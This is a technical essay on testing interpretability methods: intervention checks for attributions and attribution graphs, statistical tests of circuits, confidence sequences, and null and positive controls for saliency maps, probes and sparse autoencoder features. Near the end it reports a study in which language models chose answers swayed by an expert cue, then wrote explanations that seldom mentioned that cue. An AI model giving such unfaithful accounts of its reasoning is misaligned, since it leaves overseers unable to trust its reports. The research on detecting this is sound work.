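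The pass rate on correct code matters more as the number of tests grows. If each of 100 independent tests passes 99.9% of the time on correct code, at least one will fail in about 10% of full runs, and people soon learn to ignore failures. Stricter percentiles or more samples per test make these false failures less frequent.

Completeness tests also have an advantage over most machine-learning tests, because the correct total is known. The tolerance should be centred on that total, not on the program's average. Suppose the correct total for F is 12, but a program's totals range from 12.48 to 12.52 over 1,000 runs. A test that accepts anything within 0.03 of 12 will catch the error every time, while the same tolerance around the program's average will almost never catch it.

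## Testing attributions against interventions on the model

The completeness check is a simple intervention test because it returns every input to its baseline at once. Testing individual scores requires more specific interventions, which can expose errors that don't change the total, such as two swapped scores.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the effect that the attribution predicts for one intervention, with its sign and size.
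2. Make that intervention on inputs that played no part in choosing the components or settings.
3. Measure the change in the same output that the attribution explains.
4. Compare the predicted and measured effects in sign, size and rank.

An attribution can pass some of these comparisons and fail others. Suppose it predicts that removing each of three components will lower the output by 6, 4 and 2, and the measured falls are 3, 2 and 1. The signs and ranks agree and the correlation is exactly 1, but every prediction is twice the measured effect. If we plot the measured effects against the predicted ones, the fitted line has a slope of 0.5, whereas accurate predictions would give a slope of 1. This error doesn't matter if the claim is only about which component has the largest effect.

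Rank correlation can also understate how good an attribution is. Suppose 10 of a model's 1,000 components have real effects, and the other 990 have effects so close to zero that their order is noise. An attribution that puts the 10 at the top in the right order, and the rest in random order, gets a rank correlation of only about 0.03. Agreement on the largest effects is therefore worth reporting separately.

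Held-out inputs are needed because an attribution computed on one prompt may not carry over to similar ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. A successful intervention on a "say 'during'" feature in one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the other eleven.

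### Matching the intervention to the attribution

Each attribution method predicts the result of a different intervention. The table lists the matching intervention for each of five methods and shows a test of each method on F = x₁² · x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero.

| Attribution | Matching intervention | Predicted effects | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Raise one input by 1% | 0.24 and 0.12 | 0.2412 and 0.12 |
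| Removal | Return one input to its baseline | −12 and −12 | −12 and −12 |
| Shapley values | Switch the inputs on one at a time, in every order, and average each one's effect | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Move the inputs from baseline to final values in many small steps, taking turns, and add up each one's effects | 8 and 4 | 7.94 and 4.06 with 100 steps |
| Attribution patching | Patch the same activation in the same direction | −24 and −12 | −12 and −12 |

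The test for integrated gradients doesn't use gradients, so it can detect errors in them. With 10 steps it gives scores of (7.38, 4.62), which approach (8, 4) as the steps get smaller. The scores sum to exactly 12 for any number of steps, because the changes at each step add up to the total change in the output. A single step gives (0, 12), the same as the Shapley calculation when x₁ switches first. On a large network, a researcher can test a few inputs by slightly changing only those inputs at each point along the line.

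Removal scores and Shapley values are defined by the results of interventions, so repeating those interventions on the same inputs checks only the code. An intervention is a more informative test when the attribution method predicts its result without running it. Attribution patching makes such predictions, and they can be badly wrong, as they were for Pythia-70m in McCann's comparison.

### Saturation and redundancy

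A mismatch between an attribution and an intervention doesn't always mean the attribution is wrong. Two small functions illustrate this.

The first is the flat function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the estimated change from moving x to 0 is also 0, but the output falls by 1. The test correctly rejects the approximation, even though the code computed the gradient correctly.

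A careless test would miss this. Moving x from 2 to 1.9 leaves the output at 1, which agrees with the estimate, and a researcher who stopped there might report that x has no effect. Trying several sizes of change shows where the approximation fails:

| x moves from 2 to | Gradient estimate | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |

Zhang and Wang's curvature term doesn't help here, because the second derivative at x = 2 is also zero. Starting instead from x = 0, where the gradient is 1, gives an estimated rise of 2 for moving x to 2, twice the true change. Integrated gradients gives x a score of 1, which matches the effect of removing it.

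The second function is max(a, b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero. Setting either input alone to zero leaves the output at 1. Each input has a Shapley value of 0.5, so a researcher who expected the output to fall by that amount would reject both scores.

Both scores are correct. The first input to switch on raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each input contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other. Removing one input measures only its contribution when the other is present. Removing both lowers the output by 1, the sum of the two scores.

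The mistake was to expect a Shapley value to predict the effect of a single removal. The same problem arises inside networks when two components do the same job, as in the tiny network from *The Dead Salmons*, where either of two nodes could carry the information. If a component has a high score but removing it has no effect, the researcher should remove it together with other components before rejecting the score. Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would require 10,296 tests, but testing only the pairs among the 20 highest-scoring heads would require 190. Testing pairs can still miss redundancy, because if three components do the same job, removing any two changes nothing.

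### Edges in attribution graphs

Some predictions from an attribution graph are certain to hold, while others could easily fail. A feature's total input, before the threshold that determines whether it is active, is the sum of its incoming edges, including those from error nodes, which represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoders miss. Each edge from another feature is that feature's activation multiplied by a connecting weight.

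Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to the target is 0.5, so the edge between them is 1.5. If the target's total input is 2, switching off the source should lower that input to 0.5, and doubling the source should raise it to 3.5. Direct effects are linear when the attention patterns and normalisation denominators are frozen, so any mismatch beyond rounding error means there is a bug in the code for the edges or the intervention.

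The test has to measure the target's input before the threshold is applied. Multiplying the source's activation by −1 lowers the target's input by 3, from 2 to −1. But the target's activation can't go below zero, so it falls by only 2.

If the normalisation denominator isn't frozen, even an edge of zero can be a wrong prediction. Suppose two features write the values 3 and 4 into separate coordinates, and normalisation divides both by the length of the vector, which is 5. A target that reads only the second coordinate receives 4/5 = 0.8, and its edge from the first feature is zero. If we remove the first feature and keep the denominator at 5, the target still receives 0.8. If the model recalculates the denominator, it becomes 4 and the target receives 1.

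Freezing attention can also hide why a head attended to a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the head attended to it. Intervening on the first "Aunt" with attention frozen can't reveal the reason either, because the test holds constant the attention pattern that the intervention would otherwise change.

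Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced" to pass their steering tests, which also freeze attention. They regard knock-on effects as the real test. If the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely, inhibiting A will almost automatically inhibit B. The graph also predicts that C will weaken and the word will become less likely, and these predictions could fail.

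Whether an intervention allows knock-on effects depends on the patching method. Constrained patching calculates the changed MLP outputs once for a chosen range of layers and holds them fixed, so knock-on effects can influence the MLPs only after that range. Iterative patching recalculates the features layer by layer, which includes knock-on effects within the range, but errors build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

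### How well the graphs predicted interventions

*Circuit Tracing* reports a test on an 18-layer language model using 20 prompts. The researchers switched off each feature in the graph in turn, using constrained patching, and measured the change in the activations of later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores, which combine all the paths from one feature to another.

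This is good evidence that the graph separates strong connections from weak ones. It doesn't test whether the graph's signs are correct, because influence scores have no sign and the researchers compared them with absolute changes. A rank correlation doesn't test the sizes either. Some pairs of features also have direct edges, for which agreement is nearly guaranteed, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone could be lower.

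A second experiment tested the sizes of effects. The researchers made the same intervention in the original model and in the replacement model behind the graph, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects could diverge much more than their directions. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation causes much of the difference in size. A graph's claims about effects a few layers later therefore deserve more trust than its claims about long chains.

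Their case studies tested coarser predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers inhibited features for the 6 in 36, most of the path for the approximate size stayed intact, and the model answered 98, which has the last digit we would expect if it had added 9 to itself. When they inhibited the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, but adding 6 to itself would have given a last digit of 2. Both results are consistent with separate paths, but the second contradicts the more detailed explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself.

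The researchers also chose some settings after seeing their effects. In an example about completing an acronym, they tried several ranges of layers for each group of features and reported the range that reduced the output score most. Inhibiting one group by multiplying its activations by −1 had only a minor effect, but they saw an effect at −5. These choices make it easier to find support for the graph. Choosing the layers and strengths on some prompts and then using them unchanged on others would have been a harder test.

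One case study in *circuit-tracer* also relied on large multiples. Gemma-2 (2B), a small open model, gave "Austin" a probability of 44% as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers multiplied the activations of features for Texas by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original values. "Sacramento" then had a probability of 30% and "Austin" 9%. This shows that the features can influence which capital the model names. But the researchers changed both groups at once, so the result doesn't show whether suppressing the Texas features was necessary. It also doesn't test the weight of any edge.

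The paper on *circuit-tracer* doesn't compare edge weights with measured effects, but the library has a mode for patching direct effects that should make the comparison fairly easy. To test the code, a researcher could freeze attention and normalisation, double one feature at a time, and check that each target's input rises by the edge weight. Repeating this with both unfrozen would test the edge as a prediction about the original model, and the difference between the two results would measure how much freezing leaves out on that prompt.

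### Testing whole circuits

Edges can all be correct in a circuit that leaves out half of what the model does. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

- Preservation: the circuit should perform the task as well as the full model. The test counts how often each scores higher than the other, and the circuit fails if the split is clearly further from 50–50 than a set tolerance (10 percentage points in the experiments).
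- Localisation: removing the circuit should remove the ability. The circuit fails if the scores of what remains still depend statistically on the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every edge should be needed. The circuit fails if removing one of its edges matters no more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits that other researchers had described. Tracr had compiled two of these from programs, so the correct circuits were known.

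| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (small transformer) | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation (small transformer) | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Identifying who receives something (GPT-2 small) | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | Failed | Failed | Failed |

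The caption of their results table describes a pass as a rejected null hypothesis. That would reverse every result in the table, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.

Failures are more informative than passes, because a circuit passes the preservation and localisation tests whenever the data don't show a clear fault, and a small experiment is less likely to show one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss real faults. The preservation test also doesn't measure how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. If the model always scored 4 while the circuit scored 0 on half the inputs and 8 on the other half, the circuit would pass.

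A circuit can fail all three tests and still outperform random circuits. Shi and colleagues found that both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits 90% of the size of the full model. But the researchers could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and about 20% of the edges of the other without making either circuit less faithful.

Later research has focused on how reliable such scores are. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues' finding that a circuit's faithfulness score is sensitive to how researchers remove components, and a 2025 analysis by Méloux and colleagues of variance in interpretability results. The paper adds confidence intervals for these scores that remain valid while an experiment is running.

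### Confidence intervals that allow for monitoring

Certified Interventional Fidelity starts by making the researcher state the target quantity. It is the average of a score between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For activation patching, the score is the share of normal behaviour that the patch restores:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

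Each term is the model's output score in one of the runs. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a number of tests fixed in advance. Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. If the data are roughly normal and a researcher checks the interval at ten evenly spaced points, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value.

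A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Asiaee describes a simple version that divides the 5% error rate among all possible sample sizes, giving δₙ = 6 · 0.05/(π²n²) to sample size n. These shares add up to 0.05. The interval after n tests extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

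After 2,000 tests this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding interval with a fixed sample size. The interval is wider because it has to remain valid whenever the results are checked.

Asiaee's second version of the interval is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next scores will be above or below m. If m is the true average, no strategy has a positive expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes any m for which the gambler has reached $20.

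Establishing a claim this way takes many scores, even if they are all perfect. If every score is 1 and the gambler bets against an average of 0.90, Asiaee's limit on bet size means each score multiplies the money by at most 1.05, so reaching $20 takes at least 62 scores. In the experiments, a "reduced" network identical to the original needed 64.

Asiaee tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The reduced versions kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. For each test, Asiaee took two images and copied some of the kept units' activations from one run into the other, in both the original and the reduced network. The fidelity is the share of tests in which the two networks then predicted the same digit. These are results with 256 units kept:

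| How the network was reduced | Fidelity, 50% chance of swapping each unit | Fidelity, 10% chance | Tests to establish 0.90 at 10%, simple version | Tests to establish 0.90 at 10%, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that varied least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

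The choice of intervention affected the measured fidelity far more than the uncertainty in the estimates did. A researcher could truthfully report a fidelity of 0.98 or 0.56 for the same merged network, depending on how many units each test swapped. The method of scoring disagreement also mattered when tests swapped many units. In another experiment, counting how often predictions differed gave a fidelity of 0.67, while a measure based on the predicted probabilities gave 0.58, and the intervals didn't overlap.

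Asiaee restored between 3 and 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task that involves identifying who receives something. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 after 2,000 tests. The betting version took 102 tests to establish that recovery was at least 0.90 for the 13-head circuit, and 110 for the 3-head circuit.

Shi and colleagues' circuit for the same task failed all three of their tests. This is compatible with Asiaee's result, because restoring a few heads can bring back the correct answer even if other parts of the model also contribute. Adding ten more heads to the 3-head circuit raised the score by less than 0.01, so high recovery is weak evidence of where a circuit ends.

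The method also lets a researcher focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, then weight the results so that they still estimate the original target quantity. Asiaee suggests that this is more useful for finding failures than for confirming high fidelity, but the evidence is thin. To show that one network's fidelity was below 0.70, ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 tests, while sampling guided by past failures took 118. To show that another's was above 0.90, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and guided sampling took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs.

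A researcher who searches many components and reports the best one needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of components. For all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, this makes a simple confidence interval for a fixed sample size about 50% wider.

These intervals measure only the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests. As Asiaee acknowledges, they can't show that the score captures the mechanism the researcher cares about.

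### Interventions outside the model's usual range

An intervention can put a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a component's activation c always lies between 4 and 6, and a later unit computes max(0, 3 − c). The unit is zero on all ordinary inputs, so normal variation in c doesn't affect it. Setting c to zero raises the unit to 3, which makes the component appear to have a large effect. Replacing c with its average, 5, or with its value on another input leaves the unit at zero.

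Replacing activations with ones from a real input keeps each within its normal range, but the combination can still be unusual. For both GPT-2 circuits, Shi and colleagues found that replacing activations throughout the model with those from a similar prompt did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This didn't happen when the replacements were zeros. One possible explanation is that replacing everything reproduces an ordinary run on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes two incompatible runs. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

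Steering features with negative multiples has a similar problem, because transcoder activations can't be negative. Multiplying one by −4 gives it a value it could never have in an ordinary run. Anthropic's researchers often needed multiples like this to change the output meaningfully. In *Circuit Tracing* they suggest that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, for instance because several similar features each contribute to it. That may be right, but they would also need such multiples if the model responded only to extreme changes.

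Trying a range of strengths can help show whether a strong intervention extends a real effect or creates one by putting the model in an abnormal state. If the output starts to change as the feature falls from its normal activation to zero, the stronger intervention is probably extending a real effect. If nothing changes until the activation goes below zero, the experiment is evidence only about how the model behaves in an abnormal state. Researchers can also record each activation's range on ordinary inputs, report how many interventions fall outside it, and make equally large changes to unrelated components for comparison.

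Asiaee notes that extreme scores can come from interventions outside the usual range, and says that clipping them is often acceptable. Clipping limits their influence on the average but hides how often they occur, so reports should include the number of clipped scores with the result.

An experiment that puts the model in an unusual state can still be valid evidence when the claim is about that state. For example, if an engineer plans to control a deployed model by setting a feature to ten times its normal activation, the right test is an intervention of that strength.

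## Controls: what a method reports when there is nothing to find

Suppose removing a component from a language model lowers the score of the right answer by 0.8, but removing a randomly chosen component lowers it by 0.7. Most of the 0.8 fall then has little to do with what the first component does, so the fall is weak evidence that this component in particular matters.

A null control is a case built to lack the thing claimed, so a sound test should reject the claim there. A test that rejects every claim would also pass all null controls, so researchers need positive controls too. These are cases known to contain the thing claimed, where a sound test should accept the claim.

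### Random weights and shuffled labels

The best-known null controls in the field come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested several methods for making saliency maps. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

Their parameter test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first and worked down towards the input, comparing the map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3, a photo classifier, this took 17 stages. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

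The label test involves training a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the labels, so its accuracy was over 95% on its training images but no better than chance on new ones. A map that looks the same for both networks can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards the negative ones on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps did not change even when every weight in the network was random. After label shuffling, they changed somewhat but still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues in which guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which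 would explain why its maps look sensible whatever the weights are.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input (or its difference from the baseline), so some of the image's structure remains in the map whatever the weights are.

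Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, had already disputed an earlier workshop version of this result. Their 2018 paper, *A Note about*, attributed the high correlation to taking absolute values and to including black pixels, which always get a score of zero from integrated gradients when the baseline is black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black.

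For example, suppose eight of ten pixels are black and score 0 both before and after randomisation, while the other two score 1 and 2 before it and 2 and 1 after it. Those two pixels have swapped order, but the rank correlation over all ten is still 0.975 because the eight zeros tie for the lowest rank both times.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they used absolute values but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives about the same correlation, 0.42.

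The two groups mostly agree on the numbers, so how much the failure matters depends on how people will use the map. The failure is real for a doctor who looks at a map that leaves out the signs of the scores, because that map barely changes. It matters much less to an engineer who uses the signed scores.

### How a sound method can fail

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that randomisation tests disagreed with tests that alter the image. They replaced the 30 patches with the highest attribution scores in each image with blurred copies and measured how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, though it did worst of the four when they randomised the weights.

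One cause of the disagreement is that the randomisation test rewards noise. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images are. Part of its formula for each patch is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two identical maps give 1. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, so they give nearly 0, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would therefore do better than most real methods. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do well.

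Another cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. A partly randomised network has the form g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part that still has its trained weights and g is the random part above it. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, neither does the whole network, whatever g is. An accurate attribution should therefore give the grass zero both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should look partly alike.

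Large activations also tend to remain important. Suppose two activations are 5 and 1, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight from a normal distribution centred on zero. The larger activation still makes the larger contribution about 87% of the time. The effect can be stronger in networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network and found that its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, so a good explanation shouldn't have changed completely.

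Whether a method passes also depends on the task. In a photo of a single bird, the object that the network uses is also the one with the clearest edges, so a map of edges and a correct explanation can look alike. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for networks with random weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, add that the results depend on how the researcher draws the random weights.

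Binder and colleagues seem right to conclude that randomisation tests can establish whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that do respond. Their argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply to a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised, and such a map is useless for finding a fault in the weights. But Yona and Greenfeld's result means that Adebayo and colleagues went too far in calling some methods independent of the model. Guided backpropagation responds to the weights on some tasks and not noticeably on others, so anyone who wants to use it should run the test on their own task.

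### A p-value from random networks

None of this fixes how large a difference from a random network has to be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats that as an ordinary statistical test. The researcher chooses a score for the finding, such as the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. The next step is to repeat the whole analysis on B networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

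p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and at most 78% accurate on 20 random ones. Then p = 1/21, or 0.048. If two of the random networks had reached 80%, p would be 3/21, or 0.14.

The formula works because, if the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1). This is true for any B, so 20 random networks are enough for a valid test at the 5% level, although the trained network's score then has to rank first. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099.

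Testing several layers separately takes more random networks. If a researcher probes 12 layers and divides the 5% error rate among them, each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks. The researcher can instead score every network, trained or random, by the accuracy of its best layer. Picking the best layer then raises the random networks' scores too, so 20 of them are enough again.

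The researchers first demonstrated the problem on BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance. Because the researchers had tested many directions in many layers, the correlations would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

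The result of a larger experiment was harder to dismiss. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using the trained BERT and 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random models. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence keeps some record of which words it contains, and a word like "awful" is a good clue to the sentiment.

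The test shows that we can't conclude a model has learned something just because a probe beats guessing. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random models did grow in later layers.

The paper says that no artefacts can remain after a test against fully random networks. This claim is slightly too strong, since about one random network in 20 would still pass at the 5% level.

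Its suggested score for attributions is the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions. With a perfect attribution method, this correlation would be 1 in every network, including random ones, because a random network still computes some function. The p-value would then be 1. To test a claim about what training produced, the score has to measure the thing claimed, such as the share of the credit that goes to one attention head.

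### Choosing the null

*The Dead Salmons* lists several alternatives to a fully random network and asks researchers to report which one they used. Each null removes something different, so each tests a different hypothesis.

| Null | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture and the inputs | Everything the network learned | Does the finding depend on training? |
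| Random layers above trained embeddings | The learned vector for each word | Everything the layers learned | Do the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One block reinitialised | All the other blocks | What that block learned | Does the finding depend on this block? |
| Rotated activations | Distances between activations, and all the information in them | Their alignment with particular neurons | Does the finding depend on these particular directions? |
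| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The link between activations and labels | Could the fitting procedure get this score by itself? |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned early | What it learned later | Did the finding appear late in training? |

An experiment on geography shows why the choice of control matters. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, far more than guessing would. After the vectors passed through random layers, that figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. If the researchers had compared the probes only with guessing, they would have credited the layers with knowledge that was already in the word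 vectors.

A badly chosen null can make a test meaningless. Suppose one neuron is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, while a second neuron carries unrelated noise. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees spreads the concept over both neurons, so neither tracks it cleanly, and the claim "this neuron represents the concept" should fail. But a linear probe can undo the rotation and recover the concept perfectly, so a probe tested against a null of rotations would get p = 1 no matter how much the model had learned.

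Shuffled labels are useful for detecting overfitting. Each of BERT's layers produces 768 activations per token, and with that many inputs a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling of 300 sentences perfectly. With shuffled labels, its accuracy would be 100% on the training sentences but about 50% on new ones, if the two labels were equally common. However, shuffled labels can't detect the problem with random BERT, because the words do predict the labels there.

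These controls rarely take enough compute to justify skipping them. They require no retraining, except of probes or other tools fitted to the activations, and several take a single run of the model or less.

### What rejecting every null leaves open

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses three rates to describe how well a test works:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of null controls that the test accepts.
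- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine cases that it accepts.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, not counting nulls, that also pass a separate test of something the claim implies.

The paper's clearest example comes from physics, where researchers often want to describe a complicated system with a few variables and commonly require those variables to predict their own future. A description that maps every state to zero meets this requirement perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero. It passed on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of undefined values in the calculation. A second test checked whether the description could reconstruct chosen measurements of the system, and the all-zero description failed on all 129.

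Rejecting the empty description isn't enough, because the two tests together also accepted no useful description of any of those 129 systems. The positive controls came from simpler, constructed systems, where the tests accepted all 24 correct descriptions and none of the 72 nulls.

A similar gap appears in comparisons of neural networks. Suppose a researcher claims that a linear map W translates the activations of one model into those of another. A popular similarity score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

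‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two models' activations on the same inputs, with the averages removed, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. W appears nowhere in the formula, so no error in W can change the score.

To check this, the researchers applied a random rotation after W. Across four pairs of Pythia models, the median R² on new text fell from 0.82 to −0.96, which is worse than always predicting the average. The median CKA stayed at 0.61. Their descriptive test accepted a map if either score was above 0.5, and accepted 12 of 20 nulls.

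Many of the false acceptances happen because a map can pass on either measure. CKA alone accepted 12 of the nulls, while R² alone accepted two. But for three pairs of protein models, R² alone would have rejected at least two of the three genuine maps as well as all 15 nulls. A researcher who looked only at null controls would have thought this test was perfect.

An intervention test did better, accepting every genuine map and rejecting every null in both groups of models. The researchers changed one model's activations at a single position, used the map to make the corresponding change in the other model, and compared the effects on the two models' predictions. For the language models, the median correlation between these effects was 0.80 with the genuine maps and about zero with the nulls.

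### Features that pass and then do nothing

The third experiment used sparse autoencoders. Researchers often name a feature after the text on which it is most active. Here, the name was the next word (or part of a word) that appeared unusually often when the feature was active. A feature passed the enrichment test if that word appeared more than four times as often as usual.

This test rejected all 16 nulls, which were four kinds of broken feature in each of four autoencoders. But the nulls were easy to reject. One kind consisted of real features with added noise, which reduced their enrichment from between 137 and 187 to between 1.0 and 1.2, so even a very lax threshold would have rejected them. The researchers admit that this set of nulls tests little.

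They then removed each of the 600 most enriched features (150 per autoencoder) and measured the model's prediction error. If a feature contributes to predicting a word, removing it should increase the error more on that word than elsewhere. They applied the same test to control features with similar activity but different names.

Of the 405 features that could be evaluated, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of controls. Enrichment is therefore informative about a feature's effect, but a feature can pass the enrichment test without having the effect its name suggests.

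The 45% shouldn't be read as the share of correctly named features, for several reasons:

- The researchers excluded 191 features because their words were too rare in the test text. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to 31%. A single word fragment, the "send" in "Townsend", accounted for 118 of them, and all its appearances in the text used for naming came from one article.
- Adding a feature where it is normally silent supported 65% of the names, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.
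- The removal test wasn't always sensitive enough. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that should strongly affect the word. The test detected 90% of these in the two autoencoders from the smaller model, but only 7% and 55% in the two from the larger one.

In the two autoencoders where the positive control worked, 40% of the enriched features passed and none of the controls did. This comparison is more reliable, but it omits half of the model layers studied. The 0.5% figure for controls also depends on the scoring rule. Each feature had three controls, and the researchers counted the majority result. With one control per feature, the rate was 2%, about the rate expected by chance at their threshold.

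The researchers archived their analysis plan before the first run with matched controls, but they changed several parts of it after seeing the result. They report the original figures, 46% for features and 7% for controls, so readers can see that the changes didn't create the gap.

Counting nulls can exaggerate how thorough a test is, since six nulls that are versions of the same mistake are closer to one check than to six. The paper therefore labels each null by what it preserves and what it destroys. It also recommends including a version of the claim so weak that it is trivially true. If the claim is that a head drives a model's answer, the weak version might be "the head affects some output on some prompt". If the test gives both versions the same score, that score isn't evidence for anything more specific than the weak one.

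### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

A random direction can be too weak a control for a direction found by fitting. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example from a study of how language models explain their own answers.

Each question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular option, and that option was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then explained their answers, and in three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. A model might still use the cue while writing its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for evidence of this.

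Three kinds of evidence looked promising at first, and each had its own control:

| Evidence | Promising result | Control | Result with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the cue's effect | The top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones | A separate set of questions | 1.85 times, below the required 2.0 |
| Activations from the answer affect the explanation | Copying them across moved the prediction by 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different cue | 0.189, almost the same |
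| A direction in the activations encodes the cue | The fitted directions predicted new cases with R² = 0.95 | Directions fitted to scrambled labels | 61% to 76% of the effect |

In the second row, copying any activations into the explanation moved its prediction by about 0.19, whichever option the expert had named. Reporting only the first figure would have made this general disturbance look like a transfer of specific information.

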